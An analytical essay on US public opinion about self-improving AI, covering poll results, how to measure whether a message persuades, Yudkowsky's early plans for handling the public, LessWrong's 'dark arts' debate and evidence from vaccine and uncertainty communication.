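# Public opinion on transformative AI: candour, education and persuasion

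## What the public thinks of self-improving AI, and what it means to move an opinion

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some AI developers hope to reach it through self-improving AI (also called recursive self-improvement), in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors. Most people outside the industry don't share this hope. In the United States, large majorities think AI is already moving too fast.

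Two camps want to change what the public thinks of self-improving AI. One wants people to support building it. The other wants public pressure to slow or stop the work, often because its members see an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Both face the practical question of whether they can succeed by honestly explaining their reasons or only by using persuasion techniques, and the moral question of which techniques they may rightly use.

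### Why some developers want AI that improves itself

An AI company improves its models through a cycle of research. Someone has an idea, such as a new way of training, writes the code, runs the experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next. AI systems already do much of the work at such companies. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the hours worked by interactive AI agents at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

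Self-improvement in the full sense would begin when AI could run the whole research cycle, including choosing what to try. Each new model would take over the research from the model that built it, and if it were the better researcher, its own successor should come sooner or be a bigger improvement. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, wrote that this could speed up progress further, and that nobody knows how soon or by how much. The gains might be smaller than hoped, because even a better researcher would have to wait for computing power and for experiments to finish.

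The prospect of getting decades of science and economic growth in a few years attracts developers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes what the period to 2030 might look like under three assumptions about AI. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output grows by 15% a year, which would double the economy in about five years. For comparison, Anthropic's chief economist Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the paper, estimated in a September talk that today's models, used as they are now, could add 1.8 percentage points to yearly growth in labour productivity (Zhao, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*).

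The extreme scenario also leaves nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed and cuts labour's share of income from 60% to 45%. Both camps can therefore quote the same forecast accurately, one mentioning only the growth and the other only the unemployment.

### How far apart the developers and the public are

Sacher and colleagues compared the views of US adults and Anthropic staff. In August 2026, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults, and Anthropic asked its staff mostly the same questions, receiving 1,334 responses. The two groups roughly agreed about what AI can do now but differed on what it will be able to do by 2030. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39% of the adults. When asked about their own jobs, only 5% of US workers expected AI to be capable of 80% or more of the work by 2030, while over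 half of the staff did.

The researchers also fed each person's answers into the economic model described above. The median adult's answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language digest of the study. The median staff member's answers implied 17.1%, which is more than in the study's extreme scenario.

Between 12% and 21% of the public respondents answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out. With them included, the share of adults who expect the Nobel-level discovery drops to between 31% and 34%. The adults came from an online panel that people sign up for themselves, so the survey missed anyone who doesn't use the internet. The staff work for a company whose business depends on rapid progress, and their answers don't represent developers everywhere.

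Expecting something is also different from wanting it. Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who thought AI would do more of their own work also tended to predict higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each. So the staff don't seem to be more optimistic about how automation affects employment. An advocate who led the public to expect what the staff expect might also increase fear of unemployment.

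AI experts are much more optimistic than the public about how AI will affect work. In Pew figures reported by The Next Web (2026), 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. Robert Wiblin called the gap "night and day" when summing up an interview with Eileen Yam, director of science and society research at the Pew Research Center.

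### What the polls find

Most US adults think AI is advancing too quickly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026, found that 63% held this view, while 19% thought the pace about right, only 2% thought it too slow and 16% weren't sure. Later polls by other organisations had similar results. The AP-NORC poll of September 2026 put "too fast" at 64%, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In the same poll, eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

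For changes over time the best series is also Pew's. Since 2021 its interviewers have asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the version that Pew Research Center (2026) published, the first two answers swap places from one respondent to the next, so that neither gains from being listed first. The yearly results from Pew Research Center, in per cent, are these:

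| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Concern has grown since 2021, but nearly all of the growth came in one jump between 2022 and 2023, and concern has stayed flat since. Pew took its 2022 reading about two weeks after ChatGPT came out at the end of November, so the jump covers the months in which most people first heard of it. ChatGPT's release is the obvious explanation, though the figures can't establish that it caused the jump.

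Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey from March, found that 55% of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that most of the new pessimists previously had no opinion.

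Greater familiarity with AI has not so far brought greater approval, which casts doubt on the hope that people will come round once they have tried it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in early 2026, up from about a third in 2024, but Pew's measure of concern hardly moved over that period. Adults under 30 are especially likely to use AI, yet 48% of them expect it to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

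These findings are about AI in general, so the public's view of self-improving AI has to be inferred from questions about related topics, mainly superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported an October survey in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence. In the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News) found that Americans would rather slow development than stop it.

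Fear of extinction is much rarer when the question asks for a firm prediction. In late May and early June 2026, YouGov asked people whether they agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. The claim comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the survey didn't name. This result is compatible with Quinnipiac's 73%, because people can be concerned about a danger without believing that it will happen. It is therefore a mistake to cite the 73% as support for Yudkowsky's claim, or the 50% as proof that people aren't worried.

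Persuasion also depends on whom people trust. Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to survey nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 for the Anthropic Public Record. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. The result is easier to believe because an AI company has little reason to publish it if it isn't true. When asked to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, 48% of respondents included curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's. Advocates of self-improving AI are therefore promising something many people want, but the promise comes from companies that few people trust to make decisions about AI.

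These findings don't hold everywhere. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* cites worldwide data from Stanford in which the share of respondents expecting AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The technology alone therefore doesn't determine American opinion.

### Two polls from the same month

In the second week of May 2026, YouGov (2026), polling for *The Economist*, found that 51% of Americans felt pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 25% felt optimistic. Another poll published that month found the opposite balance, with 52% of Americans expecting AI to have a positive impact and 36% a negative one, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*. That poll was published by Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates) that campaigns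 for the AI industry's side.

The two measures of optimism differ by 27 points, which is too much for sampling error to explain. The firm RMG Research interviewed 1,000 registered voters for Leading the Future, and a sample of that size is usually within about three points of the right answer. YouGov polled all adults rather than only registered voters, but that explains little of the gap. Republicans were the least pessimistic party in the YouGov poll, yet 46% of them were pessimists, so at most 54% could have been optimists, while RMG found 60% of Republican voters positive.

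The questions are the more likely cause, and three other polls from 2026 help show how. Gottfried and colleagues asked about AI's effect on society over 20 years. YouGov (2026) asked in March about AI's effects on society, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in June and July about its impact on the United States over ten years. All three let people answer that the good and bad would be equal. The last column below shows the remainder after the positive and negative answers.

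| Poll (2026) | Positive | Negative | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | 16% | 40% | 44% |
| YouGov, March | 16% | 47% | 37% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 18% | 39% | 43% |
| YouGov, early May | 25% | 51% | 24% |
| RMG for Leading the Future, May | 52% | 36% | 12% |

The negative share in the industry group's poll is only a little below Pew's and Annenberg's. The difference is in the answers of ambivalent people, who make up a large part of the public. A question can let them say they are ambivalent or press them to choose a side. In YouGov's early May poll, which asked about optimism and pessimism, about a quarter still took neither side, and the ambivalent people who did choose don't seem to have clearly favoured either answer. In RMG's poll, they seem to have overwhelmingly chosen the positive answer. It is hard to tell why, since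 Axios gave neither the question's exact wording nor the questions that came before it.

Poll results also depend on what people are asked to judge. In a YouGov poll around the start of June, 37% expected AI to affect their own lives positively and 35% negatively. Only 17% of the same respondents expected a positive effect on the economy, while 41% expected a negative one. YouGov has found on many other topics that people are more hopeful about themselves than about everyone else. A sponsor can therefore get a more positive or negative headline, without lying, by choosing whether to ask about people's own lives or the economy. Sponsors also choose which results to release. But a sponsor's interest doesn't determine what a poll will find, as Anthropic's 15% shows.

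Even small changes in the answer options can affect a poll's results. YouGov found that 71% answered "too fast" in early May and 65% three weeks later. The three answers about pace add up to 100% in the first poll but only 88% in the second, which leaves room for people who were unsure. That difference could well explain the six-point drop without anyone having changed their mind.

### Four things a message can change

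Someone who claims that a message "moved public opinion" could mean any of four things. The message may have changed what people believe will happen, such as whether AI will make Nobel-level discoveries by 2030. Or it may have changed their approval (whether they think the prospect is good or bad), which policies they prefer, or the issue's salience (how much it matters to them compared with other issues).

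In practice, belief, approval and policy preferences can vary separately. In the expectations survey, people who expect more from AI also expect more unemployment, so stronger belief in AI need not bring more approval. The best evidence that approval and policy preferences can differ comes from a group Anthropic calls integrated users, the roughly 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home in late 2025. They worried less about every harm on the list and were much less inclined to slow or stop development. Yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, almost the same as the 71% among all Americans. An advertising campaign that made everyone as fond of AI as these users are might therefore leave support for regulation unchanged.

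Salience is the easiest to overlook, because an ordinary poll question temporarily creates it by bringing up AI. Mousicos's report that most voters oppose building superintelligence doesn't show whether any of them would switch their vote over it. Forcing people to rank priorities helps somewhat. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity and let people choose three answers, 27% chose slowing development for safety, while 47% chose legal liability for companies and 44% chose putting safety before growth. In other polls, 63% to 71% say AI is moving too fast, so many people who'd agree that it should slow down evidently want something else first.

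People who want self-improving AI therefore have to raise public approval, starting from far behind. Polls already show disapproval and support for regulation, so people who want it stopped mostly need to convince the public that the worst outcome is likely enough to worry about, if their case depends on it, and perhaps to make the issue matter more to people. A message could work well for one of these purposes and be useless for the others, so asking only whether it persuades is too vague.

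### Candour, education, rhetoric and manipulation

Arguments about honest persuasion often confuse candour, education, rhetoric and manipulation. Candour means saying what one believes and why, including what counts against one's case. Education means giving people facts, arguments and time so that they can judge for themselves. Rhetoric means choosing words, order, examples, emotion and speaker to win agreement, whether the claims are true or false. Manipulation means influencing people by bypassing or misdirecting their judgement instead of informing it.

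Candour, education and persuasion don't form a scale from good to bad, because they answer different questions. Candour depends on whether speakers say what they think, and education on what listeners have to work with afterwards. A teacher can educate a class about AI without revealing a personal view, and an activist can be candid in a ten-second slogan that teaches nobody anything.

A message can be both candid and rhetorical. Imagine an engineer at a town meeting who begins with her father's death from cancer and says she wants to build self-improving AI because it might find a cure. She then says she thinks there is a one in twenty chance of disaster, explains why, and adds that she would go ahead anyway. Opening with her father is rhetorical because she chose it to move the audience. She is also candid because she tells them what she believes, including the best reason to vote against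 her.

If she leaves out the one in twenty, everything she says is still true and her rhetoric is unchanged, but she is no longer being candid. If she instead tells the meeting that it must decide tonight or lose the chance for good, knowing there is no deadline, she is rushing people to stop them from thinking, and almost everyone would readily call that manipulation.

The version with the omission is the difficult one, and most real campaigning looks like it. Presenting an issue through one of its aspects, such as jobs or extinction, is called framing, and some framing is unavoidable because nobody can mention everything. The speaker who quotes 15% growth and the speaker who quotes one in five unemployed are both framing. Whether they manipulate their listeners depends on where one draws the line between selecting and misdirecting, and philosophers have proposed competing tests for that.

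Candour also has a practical weakness, because listeners have to guess whether the speaker means what they say. Only 15% trust AI companies to make decisions about AI, so many will guess that an executive who admits to a risk has some other motive. They may respond differently to the same admission from an independent expert.

### How to tell whether a message worked

Suppose a group writes an article arguing that governments should slow down self-improving AI, and tests whether it persuades by asking people their views before and after they read it. A week beforehand, 40% of the participants want AI slowed (the numbers here are invented). During that week, an AI system breaks into a hospital's computers, and everyone sees it on the news. After reading the article, 49% want AI slowed. The group announces a gain of nine points, but some or all of that gain may have come from the news.

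The remedy is a comparison group. A researcher recruits 2,000 people and has a computer decide at random which 1,000 read the article and which 1,000 read something about gardening. Afterwards 49% of the first group want AI slowed, and 43% of the second. The treatment effect is the difference between the two averages:

treatment effect = average response with the message − average response without it = 49% − 43% = 6 points

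Because chance alone decided who read what, the two groups should be alike in age, politics and everything else, including what they saw on the news. The hospital story raised both groups by three points, so subtracting one group's result from the other's removes that rise. The groups can still differ by chance, and with 1,000 people in each, that can shift the result about four points either way. The true effect could therefore be anything from about two points to about ten.

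Before-and-after surveys can credit a campaign with a change it didn't cause. Park notes that when Morning Consult repeated the expectations survey in September 2026 with 7,613 adults, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. An organisation that ran advertisements about AI and science during those few weeks could have claimed credit for all five points. Comparing people who chose their own exposure is no more reliable. Anthropic found that 54% of people who use AI at work every day worry about job loss, against 70% of people who don't use it at all. Using AI may make people less worried, or less worried people may be more likely to take it up. Anthropic itself offers something like the second explanation for why its heaviest users worry less.

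A randomised experiment also has limits, because the average effect can hide opinions moving in opposite directions. A six-point gain could mean that the article won over six people in a hundred and lost none, or that it won over sixteen and drove ten away. The second result is much worse for a group trying to build a broad coalition.

Answers can also change because respondents guess what the researcher wants, which is called a demand effect. Someone who has just read an article against self-improving AI, and is then asked about slowing it down, can see the purpose of the study and may give the answer it seems to call for. Randomisation doesn't remove this effect, because only the group that reads the article gets the hint. Researchers can reduce it by putting the question in a later survey that looks unrelated, or by measuring an action that takes money or effort, such as donating.

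Effects fade, so an answer given one minute after reading an article may not last the month. To find out, the researcher has to survey both groups again and recalculate the difference between them. The result will be biased if the people whom the article annoyed are more likely to drop out before the second survey. If a six-point effect has shrunk to two points by then, a campaign would need to keep repeating its message to maintain the original effect, and a single article would have little influence on an election a year away.

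Participants in an experiment also read the article because somebody pays them to. Outside the experiment, most people would scroll past it. If one person in twenty reads it and those readers still shift by six points, opinion in the whole population shifts by 0.3 of a point, too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

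## Early advocates of self-improving AI and their dispute over persuasion, 1999 to 2022

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose claim that superintelligence would kill everyone now appears in a survey question, originally wanted to build self-improving AI as fast as possible. In 1999 he called the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence the Singularity, and the people working towards it Singularitarians. He expected much of the public to react badly and planned in some detail what to tell them and when.

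### The scale of future shock

Yudkowsky thought that people recoil from ideas about the future that are too far beyond what they are used to. His scale of future shock levels, published online in 1999, ranks people by the most advanced technology they can think about calmly.

| Level | What a person can think about calmly | Typical person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Technology in everyday use | The average member of the public |
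| 1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | Technology enthusiasts |
| 2 | Medical immortality, space exploration, major genetic engineering | Science fiction fans |
| 3 | Nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), human-level AI | Transhumanists, who want technology to overcome human limits |
| 4 | The Singularity and the end of life as we know it | Singularitarians |

The scale predicts that a listener's reaction depends on the distance between the listener's level and the idea's. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) therefore advised writers to avoid jumps of more than two levels where they could. An article for readers at level 1 or 2 could discuss nanotechnology and AI. It should leave out the godlike minds that might follow and the feedback effect by which AI speeds up its own improvement, even though that effect was what he wanted people to support. For the general public,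 he thought a jump of three levels might be unavoidable, since there isn't much to say about the Singularity below level 3.

Other advocates took up the scale. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, called it "a key tool of memetic engineering", meaning the deliberate design of ideas so that they spread. The institute suggested that careful wording could move people up the scale, and that level 4 ideas might benefit from being phrased in a friendlier way for newcomers.

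Researchers could test these claims by finding out which level each participant is comfortable with, then assigning participants at random to read about technologies from different levels. If Yudkowsky was right, people should react more strongly the larger the gap between their own level and the technology's, whatever the technology. To test the advice on wording, half of a group at level 0 could read about level 2 ideas a week before reading about self-improving AI, while the other half read only about self-improving AI. If the advice is sound, the first half should end up calmer. If alarm depended instead on something like whether readers expected to lose their jobs, the scale would be of little use to a campaigner.

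Yudkowsky offered his rule as a heuristic, without evidence of this kind. The rule is also hard to refute. He wrote that future shock strengthens any reaction, good or bad, so delight and horror would both fit the rule, and only indifference would count against it. The rule would also become circular if an advocate judged people's levels by how they reacted to the message.

People disagreed about what the scale measured. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, an email to other futurists, Yudkowsky (2000) complained that nearly everyone used it to describe what fascinated them, when he had meant it to show what no longer shocked them. The Foresight Institute told readers that they had probably found their level if the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones "flaky". But finding an idea flaky means doubting it, which is different from being frightened by it.

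The post *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* treated the scale as a measure of belief and asked why people mostly move up it, since a rational person's estimate shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. It argued that people picture only one future, containing whatever they think more likely than not. Suppose a novice gives each of four technologies (nanotechnology, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion) a 20% chance, while an expert gives them 70%, 8%, 1% and 1%. Both expect 0.8 new technologies on average, but the novice pictures a future with none and the expert pictures one with nanotechnology, so the expert seems to be at a higher level. The post made an exception for level 4, which depends on a single technology, superhuman intelligence.

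Commenters replied that the scale was about emotion, and that someone who stands at the edge of a cliff every day for a month can rationally expect to be less afraid of heights by the end. One of them added that the people who consider the higher levels more correct are those already at them.

I think that last reply shows the scale's worst fault as a guide to persuasion, which is that it has no place for someone who understands self-improving AI, thinks about it calmly and opposes it. An advocate who relies on the scale will tend to treat an objection as a symptom of shock, and soften the wording instead of answering it. Pew's finding that Americans grew no less concerned as more of them used chatbots is only weak evidence against the theory, because using a chatbot may do little to prepare anyone for superintelligence.

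### Yudkowsky's plan for the public

*The Plan to Singularity* set a target of building a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Yudkowsky didn't think these were the most likely dates, but he wanted to finish before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology, which he considered the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. Given that deadline, he saw public debate mainly as a source of delay.

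Ideally, he wanted rich supporters in Silicon Valley, no interference from politicians, no television fad about the Singularity, and technophobes worried about something else. He thought the movement should campaign for public support only when it became necessary, or when the movement could withstand a public row. If the Singularity could arrive without ever becoming a policy issue, he wrote, "I think maybe we should" let it. He wanted supporters to fight attempts to regulate AI and to evade any regulations that passed, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China. He also didn't want a vote on the AI's design, even a worldwide one, because he considered design a matter for engineers.

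Yudkowsky doubted that the idea could be kept quiet for long, because someone else would spread it if his own side didn't. He thought this made the ethics of leaving out "the average guy" somewhat moot. That doesn't follow, because people may well find out about a project too late to have any say in it.

Yudkowsky nevertheless had a strict rule against lying. He divided the movement's writing into introductory articles, the websites they pointed to, and advanced material. An introduction could leave things out, but it shouldn't seem like a lie to someone who went on to read everything. He thought writers should state only what they believed and appeal only to emotions they would trust in themselves. They could describe the hopes before the risks, but he considered it unethical to use a reader's attachment to those hopes to argue that there were no risks.

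For example, Yudkowsky expected superhuman AIs to rebuild the solar system molecule by molecule. He thought a writer who knew this mustn't describe the future as a few brighter humans making scientific discoveries. But the writer could stay vague about what form the AIs' help would take, so that each reader would imagine whatever they could cope with. Yudkowsky recognised that traditional journalists would call such partial presentation a form of lying, but he argued that the web had changed things because an article could now link to the full story.

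This answer is weak because most readers don't follow the links. By Yudkowsky's own rough estimate, it took at least a thousand readers to produce one helpful Singularitarian. Most of the others would keep the milder picture, and the writer would have chosen the vague wording knowing this, so his rule falls well short of candour even though it forbids false statements. Yudkowsky held that the two pictures differed only in scale and had the same benefits, risks and moral structure, but many people would object to the scale. Someone might welcome brighter scientists and still refuse to have the solar system taken apart.

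### From speed to safety

In July 2000 Yudkowsky and his supporters founded the Singularity Institute, and he soon marked much of the plan as obsolete. He now thought a small private team might be able to build the AI without the open-source industry he had wanted to create.

The bigger change was in Yudkowsky's aim. In the plan, he most feared that a board of directors would lose its nerve at the last minute and meddle with the AI, demanding "unworkable Asimov Laws", the built-in rules of conduct that robots have in Isaac Asimov's fiction. His *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length work for the institute, treated the AI's benevolence as a design problem in its own right. In 2013, when the institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, it described him as the foremost researcher on "Friendly AI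 and recursive self-improvement". He later bluntly called for an outright halt.

This made persuasion harder. In 1999 the movement had mostly needed the public not to interfere. Now it needed at least researchers and donors to believe both that AI might become superhuman and that it could go badly wrong unless someone did difficult work first.

Dale Carrico, a rhetorician and one of the movement's most persistent outside critics, thought that better wording would only hide what was wrong with the movement. According to an opponent who debated him in the 2000s, Carrico held that promised outcomes such as immortality were radically unlikely ever to happen, that enthusiasts for nanotechnology neglected politics, and that Singularitarians resembled a religious cult in their belief in superhuman beings and an escape from the flesh. He also valued democracy for its own sake, as a way for people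 to have a say in what affects them. The opponent replied that one could find religious motives in environmentalism or socialism too, so people still had to ask whether the technical claims were true. That seems right about the cult comparison, but it doesn't answer the point about democracy, which would if anything matter more if the technical claims were true.

### The dispute over the "dark arts"

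In 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason better. Its members soon called the kind of persuasion they distrusted "dark arts". The LessWrong Wiki's *Dark arts* defined the term as rhetorical techniques that exploit people's cognitive biases to make them accept beliefs irrationally. A later version, LessWrong's *Dark Arts*, records a narrower use of the term for techniques that work equally well for true and false beliefs, which the blogger Scott Alexander called symmetric weapons.

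The post *Great Product. Lousy Marketing*, from around 2010, argued that LessWrong should use the "dark arts" of persuasion outside its own discussions. It said that members were bad at persuasion and excused themselves by calling it wicked. It compared refusing to use the dark arts in a world full of them to a pacifist asking the police to give up their weapons. It also predicted that if someone wrote a paragraph persuasive enough to turn suicide bombers into diplomats, members would respond by listing its fallacies.

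Several commenters agreed, mostly because rivals were already using such methods. One wrote that a war between two armies is bad, but a war in which only one side has an army is worse. He compared reason to small arms and the dark arts to heavy artillery, but said this was only his fear and asked whether anyone had research on their relative power. Another imagined a schoolteacher who taught children to doubt evolution, and argued that if quoting the Bible made him stop, it would protect the children's education even though he had learned nothing. Someone replied that the teacher might then tell the class that evolution was true because the Bible said so.

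The economist Robin Hanson replied that anyone who takes this attitude must be very sure of knowing what is true and good for other people. He allowed that such confidence could be justified, but asked the persuaders to consider that they might be arrogant, and how their audience would feel on learning of their attitude. When the post's author asked whether the dark arts might "sometimes" be legitimate, another commenter objected to the word "sometimes". The commenter predicted that people would promise to use the dark arts only until the Singularity, when everyone would be rational, but would never reach the point of stopping. Better reasoners would have new weaknesses to exploit, the commenter argued, and bigger disagreements to justify exploiting them. Someone replied that people get better at reasoning by removing biases, which leaves fewer weaknesses.

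Persuaders may also deceive themselves. A former member of some popular left-wing political blogs recalled that these communities had dropped their standards of argument to beat the right. He said their thinking then got worse, and they adopted policies he believed they would otherwise have rejected. This was only one person's recollection, but neither side produced anything closer to evidence.

One example used to support the argument about trust was a Christian who is persuaded to accept evolution because it fits a loose reading of Genesis. If the person who persuaded him later tells him that his religion is false, he may reasonably feel tricked and stop listening. The danger is worse for people who want to spread rationality, since their most successful converts are the most likely to notice how they were converted.

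That last problem is weaker for campaigns about AI. A voter tricked into supporting a ban on self-improving AI still supports the ban, whereas tricking someone into rationality defeats its own purpose. The objections about self-deception and trust still apply. If anything, they are stronger, because a campaigner who is wrong about self-improving AI could do enormous harm by either promoting or opposing it, and needs critics who will say so.

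Some of the quarrel was about how widely to apply the label "dark arts". Intentional Insights, a nonprofit that promoted rational thinking to a general audience, described its own simple, positive language, stories and flashy graphics as the lightest of the dark arts. It took the forum's mostly tolerant response as approval of "moderate" dark arts. A critic replied that the test was whether the writer misleads people, not whether the language is simple or complex. He suspected that the organisation had misled people by claiming that intuitive thinking happens mainly in the brain's amygdala and deliberate thinking mainly in its prefrontal cortex. The organisation accepted that misleading people was probably the main danger.

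Under the critic's distinction, telling a story is rhetoric, and it becomes manipulation only if it misdirects the listener's judgement. A false claim about the brain misdirects judgement even in dull prose. The distinction also answers an argument that had appealed to both sides, that plain, lively writing is already a mild dark art and that stronger dark arts differ from it only in degree.

### The 2022 arguments competition

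In 2022 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk from AI, ran the *AI Safety Arguments Competition*. It offered $20,000 in prizes for persuasive paragraphs or one-liners of at most 25 words, addressed to policymakers, technology executives or machine-learning researchers. The organisers barred misleading entries and would judge the rest on effectiveness and "epistemic soundness". They planned to test arguments on each audience afterwards.

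In the best-known objection on LessWrong, one user called the contest "epistemically absolutely awful" because it paid for arguments that were convincing rather than true, paid for only one side, and asked for one-liners. He allowed that it might be worth holding anyway, but he wanted enough stigma to stop people from doing such things lightly, and suggested rewarding quick, memorable communication instead of persuasion. A defender answered that if the world might be ending and reasoned argument had failed to persuade politicians, posting the contest was the rational thing to do. The forum's moderators left the post up but took it off the front page, which they reserve for attempts to explain rather than persuade.

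The organisers replied that they wanted only arguments that were both sound and effective. Other members suggested paying for refutations, or giving half the money to arguments against worrying about AI. An organiser said that good reasoning doesn't require equal prizes for both sides, particularly in a community whose opinions lean one way, but that the team would discuss opening the contest to arguments from either side.

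If the judges could spot falsehoods, the reply answers the charge that the contest rewarded them. Spotting them would have been hard in some cases, because a hidden flaw can make an argument convincing, and choosing the most convincing of several hundred entries tends to select for such flaws. The reply is a weaker answer to the problem of one-sidedness, because every entry in a collection can be true while the collection leaves out the best reasons for doubt. A 25-word line has almost no room for those reasons, so a policymaker who hears it depends on the speaker to supply them.

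The Center for AI Safety's *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials* announced the results in August 2022. There were more than 800 entries, many drawn from existing work. With the help of 29 volunteers, the staff chose about 80 and checked their facts. The announcement mentions no results from the planned audience tests. When a reader asked for the winners to be ranked by effectiveness, the staff replied that they didn't have enough data and that the best argument would depend on the audience.

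## Candour about vaccines and climate change

Both sides of the LessWrong dispute were guessing how well honest explanation works. Researchers have better evidence from older controversies over nuclear power, genetically modified food, climate change and, above all, vaccines. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities had to decide how much to admit about side effects and gaps in the data while people were still deciding whether to get vaccinated.

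### The deficit model

Scientists and officials have often assumed that people resist a technology because they don't understand it, and that teaching them the science would win them over. Social scientists call this the deficit model. Both sides of the AI debate have a version of it. A developer may think people would welcome self-improving AI if they understood what it could do, while a campaigner may think the same understanding would lead them to demand a halt.

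*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) pooled 193 national surveys, conducted in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004, to test whether people who know more about science also view it more favourably. The surveys asked factual quiz questions, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and opinion questions, such as whether modern science does more harm than good. For each survey, the paper estimated how well quiz scores predicted favourable attitudes among people of the same age, gender and education.

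The average coefficient was 0.08, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's scores are spread. Someone who does better on the quiz than 84% of people is predicted to be more favourable to science than about 53% of people, compared with 50% for someone with an average quiz score.

The link was stronger for science in general, at 0.14, roughly zero for genetically modified food, and slightly negative for environmental science. One of the survey items on environmental science was the claim that science will solve our environmental problems with little change to our way of life, and knowing more science doesn't seem to make people more willing to believe such promises. When the quiz covered biology and genetics instead of general science, knowledge had a small positive link with attitudes to modified food, at about 0.07. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024),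 in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, later found a positive link between knowledge and attitudes to science in all but one of 144 countries, so the pattern is very widespread, though weak.

With a correlation this small, ignorance of textbook science can't explain much of why people disagree about technology. Teaching people may still be useful. The surveys compared people who already knew different amounts, and people who like science may learn more of it, which is why Allum and colleagues avoided causal claims. An average near zero can also hide effects in opposite directions. Allum and colleagues cite British research in which people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology tended to be either strongly for it or strongly against it. And if hardly anyone knows an important fact, a survey can't show how people would react to learning it, so someone has to tell them and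 see how they respond.

Denmark had a discouraging experience of this with the vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. According to *Vaccination against HPV*, more than 80% of Danish girls were fully vaccinated when the vaccine was introduced in 2009. From 2013 the media reported on girls who had fallen ill some time after vaccination, and in 2015 a television documentary suggested that the vaccine was to blame. Uptake fell steeply, although no evidence had shown that the vaccine was unsafe. Health professionals restated the facts about its safety, but uptake didn't recover, so the Danish Health Authority ran a campaign with the country's medical association and cancer society to regain trust. One country's experience can't settle the matter, but this is what we would expect if parents had heard the facts but doubted the people giving them.

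### Admitting uncertainty

Experts often worry that the public will trust them less if they admit to being unsure. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In one, participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people were unemployed in the United Kingdom. One group saw only that figure, another also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third also read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

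The table gives the pooled effects of the range and the verbal statement, compared with giving the figure alone. Each effect is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Statement in words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
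| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

People who saw a range understood that the number was uncertain, and the range hardly affected their trust in whoever produced it. A verbal statement that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower" reduced trust more. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range is precise enough to stop people from reading an admission of uncertainty as incompetence. The loss of trust also seems fairly reasonable, since "somewhat higher or lower" could mean almost anything.

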